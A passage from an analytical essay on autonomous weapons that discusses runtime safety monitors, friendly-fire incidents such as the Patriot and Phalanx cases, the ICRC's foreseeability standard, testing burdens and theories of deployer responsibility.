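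Some engineers verify the backup controller in advance, while others make no assumptions about it and have the system keep a recently computed safe path to fall back on. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. A commander could likewise trust a munition to stay within its boundary without having to trust its planning software.

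*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only while the safety controller and the switching module keep running, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Running them on a separate processor helps. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that duplicate components often share the same faults, especially if they rely on machine learning, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this problem. If the munition's planner and monitor use the same satellite receiver, one fake signal can give both a false position, in which case the veto adds no protection.

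A monitor is also simple only if it can check a limit by measurement alone. To enforce a limit on target class, it would need its own recognition software.

### What to do at the boundary

Under the American directive, a weapon that can't keep to its limits has to stop or request operator input, but how it should stop depends on the limit. At the edge of its area, the munition can turn back and keep searching. When its time runs out, it has to end the mission. If it can no longer determine its position, it should hold fire, because it can't confirm that a strike would fall inside the area.

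Some actions can't be stopped partway through. Suppose a dive takes 15 seconds and the munition can't pull out during the last three. If the time limit expires in those three seconds, the munition can't comply. The monitor should therefore refuse any dive that would end after the deadline. With a 20-minute limit, the last permitted dive starts at 19 minutes and 45 seconds.

The munition cannot ask for permission to attack while the enemy is jamming its radio. Even without jamming, the answer may come too late, and the request may reveal the munition's position. The safest rule for this munition is to treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise an enemy could remove the limit by jamming. However, an enemy could then protect the radar the same way.

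If satellite navigation is jammed, the munition can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows with time. If it grows by one metre a second, the margin is 300 metres wider after five minutes, and the area in which the munition can fly freely shrinks from 79 to 69 square kilometres. Fake signals are worse, because the munition may not detect them and so may never widen its margin. The ICRC argues that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

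People can die when a defensive weapon does not fire. In 1987, two missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was normally in manual mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain said the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. Lists of wrongful attacks leave out such failures to fire.

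### Six incidents

Limits can fail in three ways. The weapon or its crew may break a limit. A limit may be badly drawn, so that it permits an attack that the people who set it could have foreseen and excluded. Or an attack that nobody anticipated may fall within sensible limits. The table sorts six incidents by the most likely type of failure.

| Incident | Limits in force | Harm | Most likely failure |
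|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic mode against incoming threats | Rounds hit USS Missouri; no casualties | Badly drawn |
| Phalanx on the Yuugiri, 1996 | Confirm the towing aircraft's position before firing | Aircraft lost; two aviators slightly hurt | Broken |
| Patriot and RAF Tornado, March 2003 | Missile criteria, friend-or-foe check, self-defence rules | Two dead | Badly drawn |
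| Patriot and US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Standard launch procedures | One dead | Broken |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A specific place and, reportedly, a target class | Three dead | Badly drawn |

Soldiers launched the missiles in the two Patriot shootdowns, so neither case strictly involves an autonomous weapon. Both are still relevant because an aircraft had been misidentified as a missile and the soldiers acted on that error, as the supervisor of an autonomous weapon might.

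### Limits that people broke

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E aircraft was towing a target so that the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri could practise with its Phalanx gun. The gun hit the aircraft instead. The two aviators ejected, and a boat from the destroyer rescued them. The accident was at first attributed to a mechanical fault, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese inquiry found the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that it also faulted the captain for missing the mistake.

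A lock that kept the gun from firing until someone entered confirmation of the aircraft's position might have prevented the accident. How much it would have helped depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, the target would have trailed the aircraft by more than 20 seconds on the longer cable, but by only about half a second on the shorter one. With a gap that short, confirming the aircraft's position would have done little to keep the gun from hitting it.

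The F/A-18 case is less clear. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two Patriot batteries misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the shootdown killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the public summary gave no details. The summary took more than 20 months to be released, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Without knowing which procedures the soldiers violated, outsiders can't tell whether following them would have saved the pilot.

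### Limits that let the wrong target through

Eleven days earlier, a Patriot battery in Kuwait had shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The battery's system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria for this classification were "very broad" because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. The British inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

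The crew followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command also concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Even a perfect monitor would have allowed the launch, because the aircraft met every condition in the software.

Several safeguards failed together. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of identification check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to describe this isolation, not to suggest that the battery's software chose when to fire. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their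 training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in which it was used. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even one error per million observations could lead to several wrong identifications. The board recommended giving operators more control.

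In the Phalanx incident of 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, states that the gun "malfunctioned" during a real missile attack. But TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the incident later that day, during a false alarm that began when the crew of another ship saw smoke on the shore.

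"Malfunctioned" may be the wrong word, because chaff is supposed to look like a target to radar. The Jarrett was only two to three miles from the Missouri, and a no-fire sector in the battleship's direction would have prevented the hits, though it would also have left a gap in the frigate's defences. A badly drawn limit is therefore the more likely explanation. If the gun did malfunction, the incident counts as a broken limit.

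In the best-documented recent case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Operators had directed it towards a specific place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times report based on Ukrainian officials and experts. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with object-recognition software that they could still read. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a newsletter article, adds that the software was trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall near people sheltering. It had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back.

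If this account is right, the drone attacked the kind of object its makers had chosen, in roughly the place its operators had chosen. The miss resembles an artillery shell landing wide. The worse fault was in the limits, which directed the drone to fuel tanks at a petrol station, where civilians were likely to be. The drone would still have gone there with devices that enforced those limits perfectly.

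### The disputed attack in Libya

Many people know the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. That claim comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reported that in 2020, forces allied with Libya's government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

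The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the troops. The drones' ability to attack without a link also doesn't prove that they did so. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. A Verge article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's forces, but in the panel's report it refers to their air-defence systems.

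The sourcing is also uncertain. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traces the claim to a single confidential source. The footnote citing that source follows a sentence about electronic jamming, so it may not support the claim about the Kargu-2. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, though it had an obvious interest in denying it.

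Such doubts are hard to settle because, as UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* explains, people on the ground can't tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one, and even examining the hardware may not reveal what it can do. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia revealed more because the missing antenna ruled out an ordinary radio link. Nobody has published the settings of the drone used in Libya or a record of its commands, so it is impossible to say whether any limit failed.

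### What so few cases can show

These six incidents show that some failures happen, but not how often. Four of them harmed the attacker's own side or an ally, so the armed forces involved had witnesses, records and a strong reason to investigate. Investigators rarely get the same access after an attack on enemy civilians, and near misses may leave no public record. Two of the six also involved the same type of weapon in the same war.

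Even the Patriot figures can give very different impressions. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500, which sounds rare, but two seems alarming given that they engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the same war. Keeping people in charge does not prevent such mistakes. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, in an attack that was not autonomous.

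None of the six is clearly an unanticipated attack inside sensible limits. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. After an accident, investigators can usually think of a limit that would have prevented it, so they may record an attack that nobody foresaw as the result of a badly drawn limit. There are also only five incidents that can be sorted. Even if they were a random sample, finding no such attack among them would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share as high as 45%. Nobody has reported that any of the six involved an optimizing weapon, so they provide almost no evidence about how often one would surprise its deployer.

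## What must the deployer foresee before activating the weapon?

The deployer has to choose the limits before activation, when nobody yet knows the exact target, time or place of the attack. How much the law requires of the deployer depends on when an attack begins and how certain the deployer must be about what follows.

### The ICRC's standard

The ICRC said in October 2025, and again in March 2026, that each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something, it is carrying out an attack that began when the weapon was activated. On this view, the deployer must judge before activation whether "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation and whatever triggers them.

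According to the ICRC, the deployer must make the legal judgements before activating the weapon, because only people can make them and the activated weapon can attack without anyone doing so. Amended Protocol II similarly applies several rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, rather than when someone steps on it.

In one ICRC example, a commander launches an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In another, the attack is indiscriminate because the commander doesn't know what else could trigger the weapon. On this reading, ignorance makes the attack unlawful even if the weapon hits the right target. The commander also has to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors.

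The deployer only has to allow for changes in circumstances that are "reasonably foreseeable and relevant", so the standard is less absolute than "all possible strikes" suggests. A bus that leaves its usual route ten minutes after activation may not be foreseeable. But any plan the munition's software could choose is a possible strike, even if it would surprise the commander. This makes the standard very hard to meet with an optimizing munition, which is why the ICRC insists on strict constraints.

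### When an attack begins

Suppose the commander activates the radar-hunting munition at noon. It flies 50 kilometres with its seeker off, starts searching at about 12:08, selects the radar at 12:20 and hits it a few seconds later. Lawyers could say the attack began at any of these moments.

SIPRI (2021) describes two ways to decide when an attack begins. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be when the weapon selects a target, when it identifies a possible one, or when it starts comparing its surroundings with the target profile. The other is to look for the act that sets the attack in motion. For a mine, that act is placing it, and the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably activating it. SIPRI says weapons that start searching only after they reach their area may be an exception, so this munition's attack might begin at 12:08.

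The United States, by contrast, argued in a 2019 paper quoted by SIPRI (2023) that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Some participants at a SIPRI expert workshop in Stockholm replied that "every shot is an attack".

The number of attacks matters because each new attack requires a new legal assessment. Suppose four munitions strike four radars, and one of the strikes is likely to kill people in a nearby house. The commander can weigh those deaths against the advantage of destroying all four radars if the strikes form one attack, but may have to weigh them against the advantage of that one strike if each is a separate attack. The ICRC takes a middle position, counting the strikes separately but allowing the commander to consider what each one contributes to any wider assault on the enemy's air defences.

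The commander would still have to think ahead if the attack were held to start later. The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and planning comes before the attack. At 12:20 only software is selecting targets, so if no person has made the legal judgement by then, nobody will. This seems the best argument for the ICRC's approach, and it doesn't depend on states agreeing on what an attack is.

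When the attack begins may affect how long before the strike a human can make the required judgement. According to SIPRI's 2023 report, the United States and Britain accept judgement made well before a strike if the technology and circumstances allow it. Other states want it made closer to the strike, especially where civilians may be present. If the attack begins at 12:08 and the radio still works, the commander may have to check the latest pictures of the area before letting the search start.

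SIPRI's 2021 study suggests that changing the target profile during a mission might begin a new attack, whereas resuming a suspended attack might not. A new attack would presumably need a new assessment. If the munition requests another 20 minutes, as the American directive allows, a careful commander would treat the request as a new decision, because the first judgement covered only the first 20 minutes.

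Some states and experts go further and infer from the duty of "constant care" that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. SIPRI cites the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who argues that the duty to take precautions may restrict autonomous weapons more than the other main rules do. Opponents reply that a duty to supervise could make ordinary missiles unlawful if nobody can recall them after launch.

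### How certain the deployer must be

States broadly agree that the law doesn't require certainty, according to SIPRI's 2023 report, but they disagree about what it does require. The United States asks for a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. Germany has argued that humans need not intervene after activation if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully. Others want the user to be "reasonably certain" of the effects. None of these standards is numerical, and the law sets no maximum failure rate. The Geneva draft's rule that users must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects also leaves open how certain they must be.

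Participants in the Stockholm workshop identified six things that a user should know:

- what the weapon could attack in its area and period
- what influences whether and when it attacks
- which features of the surroundings affect how it works
- how and when the user can intervene
- what bears on the lawfulness of the attack
- how likely errors and misidentifications are

None of the six expressly covers the method of attack, though a plan to bring down a bridge would clearly affect whether the attack is lawful. The report also suggests that users need to understand how an algorithm works if it recommends actions, but not necessarily if it only describes data. By that standard, someone deploying an optimizing munition would need to understand more about how it works than someone deploying one with a fixed trigger rule.

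A good-faith standard could reward commanders for asking few questions, since they would then have little information to assess. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets limits this, as does a 1987 ICRC commentary that tells commanders to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. States and experts also seem to agree that an error nobody intended or foresaw isn't a violation if the attacker had taken enough care, so surprise alone doesn't excuse a commander.

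The ICRC's standard and a good-faith standard often lead to the same result for a munition with a fixed trigger rule, because a careful commander can list what might match the profile. They differ more for an optimizing munition, because a reasonable commander might never think of the bridge attack, and the first such attack might be lawful under a good-faith standard. But once a test or an earlier mission has recorded such a plan, later commanders have much less reason to be surprised by it, so an army that shares these records raises the standard its own commanders must meet.

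### The testing burden

Tests can provide assurance, but the number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose six conditions affect the munition: the hour, weather, traffic, jamming, the radar crew's activity and the direction of approach. If each has five levels, there are 5^6 = 15,625 combinations to test.

Suppose the commander wants a failure rate below 1% in every combination, counting as a failure any strike that the commander would not have authorized. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.99^n. This falls to 5% when:

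n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

About 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Testing all 15,625 combinations of conditions this way takes about 4.7 million trials. If the commander launches only at a set hour, in clear weather and from the north, three conditions still vary, which leaves 125 combinations and 37,500 trials. At ten live flights a day, those trials would still take more than ten years, so engineers would have to simulate most of them.

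Even 37,500 trials may be too few. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 125 combinations, about six of them would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 125 at once, engineers would need roughly 780 trials of each, or about 97,000 in total. Even a munition with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail at least once in about a quarter of the combinations if each were tried 300 times. After one failure, a combination needs 473 trials instead of 300 to support the same conclusion, provided there are no more failures.

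Fixing a condition helps only for as long as the condition holds. The commander can choose clear weather for a 20-minute search but can't count on it lasting four hours, so a short time limit also protects the value of the tests. The example's other three conditions depend on civilians and the enemy, so the commander can't fix them by order.

### Sharing evidence between combinations

Engineers need fewer trials if they can learn something about other combinations from the results in one. Suppose every failure comes from one condition, or from two acting together, such as heavy traffic in fog. Engineers then only have to test every pair of levels, which they can do with 25 well-chosen combinations.

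| Assumption about failures | Conditions that vary | Combinations tested | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination may behave differently | Six | 15,625 | 4.7 million |
| Any combination may behave differently | Three | 125 | 37,500 |
| At most two conditions cause a failure | Six or three | 25 | 7,500 |
| Only the average failure rate matters | Any number | A random sample of missions | 300 |

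If failures were this simple, fixing three conditions would save no trials, because 25 combinations are enough either way. Tight limits are most useful when engineers can't assume this, because the limits make it feasible to test all 125 combinations.

The last row requires little testing because it allows rare disasters. A combination that occurs in one mission in 1,000 could fail every time, and a test of 300 randomly chosen missions would have about a 74% chance of never including it. A low average failure rate might be enough for someone who wants "sufficient assurance", but it can't meet the ICRC's standard, which covers every possible strike.

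Using test results from one set of conditions to predict behavior in another is also riskier with an optimizing munition, because a small change in conditions can make it switch plans. It might dive on the radar in light and heavy traffic but attack the bridge in moderate traffic. Testers should also record how the munition attacked, because a record of hits alone would count the bridge attack as a success.

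### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose a travelling fair arrives in the valley with a ride whose turning arm resembles a radar antenna to the munition's sensors. If nobody listed fairs as a condition and no trial included one, even 4.7 million successful trials would provide no evidence about how the munition would respond to the ride. Adding the fair as a fourth varying condition with five levels would raise the total from 37,500 trials to 187,500. But once someone has thought of the fair, the commander can exclude the field where it stands without more trials.

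The enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed. Software changes can make earlier test results unreliable, and the ICRC wants a new legal review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

Scenario exercises can help people find missing conditions. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) contains 29 scenarios from an imaginary war between two states, including a strike on air defences in a city, and others from a conflict with an armed group. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, had announced a "field manual" that appears to be the same work. According to UNODA, UNIDIR also scheduled four workshops based on the scenarios for delegates to the Geneva talks in August and September.

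Participants in an exercise choose a scenario, add their own weapon and rules, and ask what the commander needs to know. They then vary conditions such as civilian presence or the quality of intelligence, making them favourable, adverse or uncertain, and reconsider their conclusions. The facilitator records each change and watches for unstated assumptions. Mixing lawyers, engineers and officers should help, because someone who knows the area may mention a local fair that an engineer would not.

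These exercises provide limited evidence. Six variables with three possible values each would give a scenario 3^6 = 729 versions, and a workshop can discuss only a few. Persi Paoli and colleagues also leave out specific weapons and offer no legal conclusions. A completed exercise therefore shows only that its participants considered some possibilities, and the commander who later activates the munition may not have been one of them.

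### Evidence about the deployer

Commanders can write down the assumptions that link the general evidence to a particular launch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes about future treatment. For the radar mission, the commander might write that the search may last 20 minutes because traffic is normally below ten vehicles an hour, and that the munition must abandon the attack if it detects more. Anyone reviewing the strike could then check whether the assumption was reasonable and whether the munition obeyed the condition.

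The record should date from before activation, since it is easy to write down a risk after it has caused harm. It should also be specific to the mission, because a standard list of 500 hazards attached to every mission doesn't show that the commander thought about any of them.

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) explains that a belief can be correct without being justified, as when a soldier correctly identifies a civilian by luck. Devitt also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for knowledge, which includes asking whether the person would have believed something else if the facts had been different. A reviewer could apply this test to a commander's written assumptions. If the commander writes "no civilian traffic" before every mission, whether the road is empty or full, the phrase is poor evidence that the road is empty, even when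 it is true.

A more direct check would have the commander predict what the munition will do in simulated missions. Before each run, the commander would describe the attacks that could follow, including their methods, and a reviewer would count any attack outside that description as a surprise. By the same calculation as before, 59 missions without a surprise would put the rate of surprise below 5% with 95% confidence. The descriptions would have to be narrow, because "it may attack anything in the area" could never be wrong. The test would still miss a situation like the fair unless the simulator's builders had included it.

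## Does setting the limits make the deployer responsible for what happens inside them?

A commander who can predict a munition's attacks in a simulator knows something about the weapon. Knowledge is one of three grounds on which a deployer might fairly be held responsible for a strike, along with control over what happened and acceptance of the risk beforehand. People often have one without the others. A meteorologist may know that a storm will sink a ship but can't control the storm. Someone who throws a bottle out of a window without looking controls the throw but doesn't know whom it will hit. An insurer accepts the risk of a house fire but neither foresees nor causes it.

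Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Philosophers who reject this conclusion each tend to rely on one of these grounds more than the others, so limits that satisfy one philosopher may not satisfy another.

### Knowing what might happen

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* ties moral responsibility to knowledge and free choice, as Matthias does. On this account, nobody is morally responsible for an outcome they could not have foreseen.

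A smaller area gives the commander less to learn about. But the commander may not know why a limit exists, even if the manufacturer's engineers do.

The advance control directive that Devitt proposes could pass that knowledge on. It would describe the weapon's sensors and weaknesses, the terrain and weather that suit it, and the missions it may fly. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorized. Devitt adds that commanders do not decide freely enough to be responsible if someone who wants a particular answer gives them only part of the relevant information.

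One objection is that people can sign a form without considering its contents, and experience in medicine supports this. According to Devitt, medical care directives have had some use, for example with dementia patients, but much of the evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors rarely discuss an illness in enough depth to cover how it develops. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that engineers can restrict it to functions people can plan for. This makes the munition more likely to follow the directive, but it doesn't make the commander more likely to have understood it.

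In medicine, a care directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with experts over time than if they discussed it only once. Reviewers could ask a commander similar questions, such as who explained the limits and which alternatives the commander rejected. A commander who can explain why the weapon searches for 20 minutes instead of 40 has probably thought about what might change during the extra 20 minutes.

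Approving each strike by hand doesn't avoid the problem. The United States pointed out at the Geneva talks, in a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". A commander who spends an hour working through the limits may judge the attack more carefully than an operator who has two seconds to approve it.

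### Controlling the outcome

Schulzke relies on the military chain of command, which distributes responsibility among people at different levels and restricts the autonomy of those below them. If an autonomous weapon operates inside this system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can be held responsible for what it does. An operating envelope fits this model well, since a commander who confines a munition to one valley is doing much the same as one who gives a platoon its boundaries.

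The comparison works less well after something goes wrong. If the platoon burns down a farm, its lieutenant is responsible for that decision, and the commander is responsible for the orders and the supervision. A munition has no lieutenant, so the lieutenant's share might pass to the commander, or no one might bear it.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that responsibility passes up to the deployer. They compare the deployer to someone who hands a learner driver the keys and lets them drive alone. The learner's partial competence doesn't excuse that person, just as a child soldier's doesn't excuse the adults who armed the child. The comparison is convincing when handing over the keys was negligent. It is less convincing if the driver had passed a test and nobody had reason to expect a crash, which is closer to the position of a commander who launches a well-tested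 munition within careful limits.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over the harm autonomous weapons cause. It argues that, roughly, commanders control an outcome if it would follow from their order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without the order. The argument covers only commanders who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon, and it does not address what they knew.

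In the radar mission, the commander easily passes the second half of this test, because a munition that is not launched hits nothing. Whether the commander passes the first half depends on how the outcome is described. If the commander orders a search of 25 square kilometres that contain the radar, the munition attacks something about 84% of the time and the radar about 71% of the time. It collapses the bridge only if the radar happens to pass beneath it. None of these outcomes follows from the order in every similar situation. But in every such situation, any strike will fall inside the area, provided the position check works. If a rule permits only a direct dive, any strike will also be a dive. Limits therefore give the commander control over some features of a strike, even if its exact target and moment stay open. Himmelreich also offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so a commander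 who fails it might still have some other kind of control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask for more. As Devitt explains, they build on guidance control, an idea from the philosophy of free will. People have guidance control if they can reason about an action beforehand, take moral considerations into account, change course because of them and decide for themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines. The "tracking" condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

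Limits track moral reasons only roughly, because a fixed limit follows a reason only while the facts stay as they were when someone set it. A no-strike circle around a school stands in for the reason "do not kill children", and the munition can obey the circle without understanding the reason. But if the class walks down to the river for a lesson, the circle no longer protects the children.

The tracing condition is easier to meet, perhaps too easy for deciding whether the deployer is responsible. A factory engineer who understands the limits could satisfy it, even if the commander has never read them. The munition might then be under meaningful human control without the commander being responsible for the strike.

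Devitt's example of two archers suggests what else the commander would have to do. The expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, while the novice shoots without considering the conditions and hopes to hit. Neither can call the arrow back. A commander who sets the limits to suit the day's traffic and the latest intelligence is like the expert, while one who accepts the factory settings is more like the novice, even if those settings happen to be tight.

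### Measuring the deployer's influence

Engineers have tried to put a number on the human share of control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define it as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is what the human and the machine together end up doing, and Y is everything the automation has sensed, worked out and selected. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

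H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among four equally likely options has two, and a certain result has none. The numerator, H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty about the result that remains once Y is known. This uncertainty must come from the human because the model has no other source of randomness. The score is 0 if the automation completely determines the result and 1 if the result is independent of the automation.

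Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an operator who makes the final decision about every object that a weapon's software classifies. They compare the sensitivity of the operator and the software, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. The operator's score falls below 20% if the software is more than twice as sensitive, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive, because a sensible operator defers to better software. If the two are equally sensitive, the score is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor. The score can rise if the operator and the designers value the possible outcomes differently, because the operator then relies less on the software's advice.

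These results weaken the case for having someone approve every strike. If the munition recognizes radars far better than its operator, the approval changes very little, though the operator may still be blamed.

The formula can cover a deployer who sets the limits and then leaves the munition to act, although the example does not. In a simple version, the area has four quarters with four objects in each, and the munition always hits one object, with each equally likely. The table shows the commander's score if the commander chooses independently of the munition and picks each quarter equally often when there is a choice.

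| Where the munition searches | How often the commander launches | Objects it could hit | Commander's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | Every time | 16 | 0% |
| The same quarter every time | Every time | 4 | 0% |
| A quarter the commander picks for each mission | Every time | 4 | 50% |
| Whole area | Half the time | 16 | 33% |
| The same quarter every time | Half the time | 4 | 50% |
| A quarter the commander picks for each mission | Half the time | 4 | 67% |

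The third row has 16 possible results, so H(Z) is four bits. The commander's choice of quarter accounts for two of those bits and the munition's choice of object for the other two, which gives 2/4.

Limits can therefore raise the score, but mainly if the commander makes a real choice. If the commander always launches, a quarter that the factory chose years ago adds nothing to the score, although it is just as small as one chosen that morning. The factory's limit does raise the score if the commander sometimes refuses to launch, because it leaves less for the munition to decide.

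A high score doesn't show that the commander understood anything. Someone who picked the quarter by rolling a four-sided die would also score 50%. A commander who studied every mission carefully but always had good reason to launch over the whole area would score zero. The measure also assumes stable probabilities, which is doubtful against an enemy that adapts. Douer and Meyer designed it to average over many future events and to help people compare designs, which seems the right use for it. An army can use it to find out, before buying a weapon, whether that weapon would leave its commanders almost nothing to decide.

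### Accepting the risk beforehand

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a deployer can be responsible without controlling the outcome. They propose that a president or general agree in advance to take the blame or praise for whatever the weapons do, and compare this to signing a blank cheque. Ships' captains already accept similar responsibility for their officers' actions, even when the captains did nothing to cause them. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that this resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent makes it fair. They don't endorse such weapons, and they conclude that nobody should deploy them if nobody is willing to accept responsibility.

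They also dismiss limits as an answer to Sparrow. In their view, restricting what a robot can decide is like shutting it in a box, which prevents the harm but avoids the philosophical problem. This objection is fair for the machines Sparrow imagined, but a commander using a radar-hunting munition has no reason to mind if limits avoid that problem.

Limits could improve their proposal by capping the damage for which a commander accepts responsibility. A commander who sends one munition to search 25 square kilometres for 20 minutes accepts responsibility for, at most, the damage that one warhead could do there in that time. The commander can estimate this without listing every plan. But the estimate has to start from the target in the area that would cause the most damage if hit, not the intended one, so the maximum may be enormous if the area contains a dam.

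Some philosophers set a stricter standard. They call using an unpredictable weapon a moral gamble, in which the deployer hopes that nothing terrible will happen but accepts the blame if it does, as a judgement on their own character and not just a duty of rank. They allow this gamble for weapons meant to disable equipment or temporarily incapacitate people, but not for weapons meant to kill. On this view, a target-class limit could decide whether the gamble is permissible. A munition limited to unmanned radars would be permitted, even though it might accidentally kill a passing farmer.

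An officer's consent to take responsibility also has to be free. Champagne and Tonkens would make accepting responsibility a condition of holding the office, and they say that anyone who forces an officer to accept it becomes responsible instead. Ordinary career pressure is harder to classify, because a captain who refuses before a mission may lose the command to someone who agrees, while a president can decline to run for office. Their proposal is therefore more convincing for the most senior leaders, although those leaders usually know the least about any particular strike.

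The people under the munition have not consented to the risk it poses. Simpson and Müller address this by asking whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They require that civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an entirely human force, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They compare such a weapon to a dam, which could burst and drown the villagers below but still makes them safer if floods would otherwise have killed more of them.

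Reducing the total number of expected deaths does not by itself justify raising some people's risk. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which everyone faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11, but ten of them are among a million people whose individual risk has risen fivefold. They consider the second policy objectionable unless something else justifies it. The same reasoning applies to area limits. A commander who moves the search area from a town to a hamlet may reduce expected deaths, but the people in the hamlet could reasonably ask why they should bear more risk than before.

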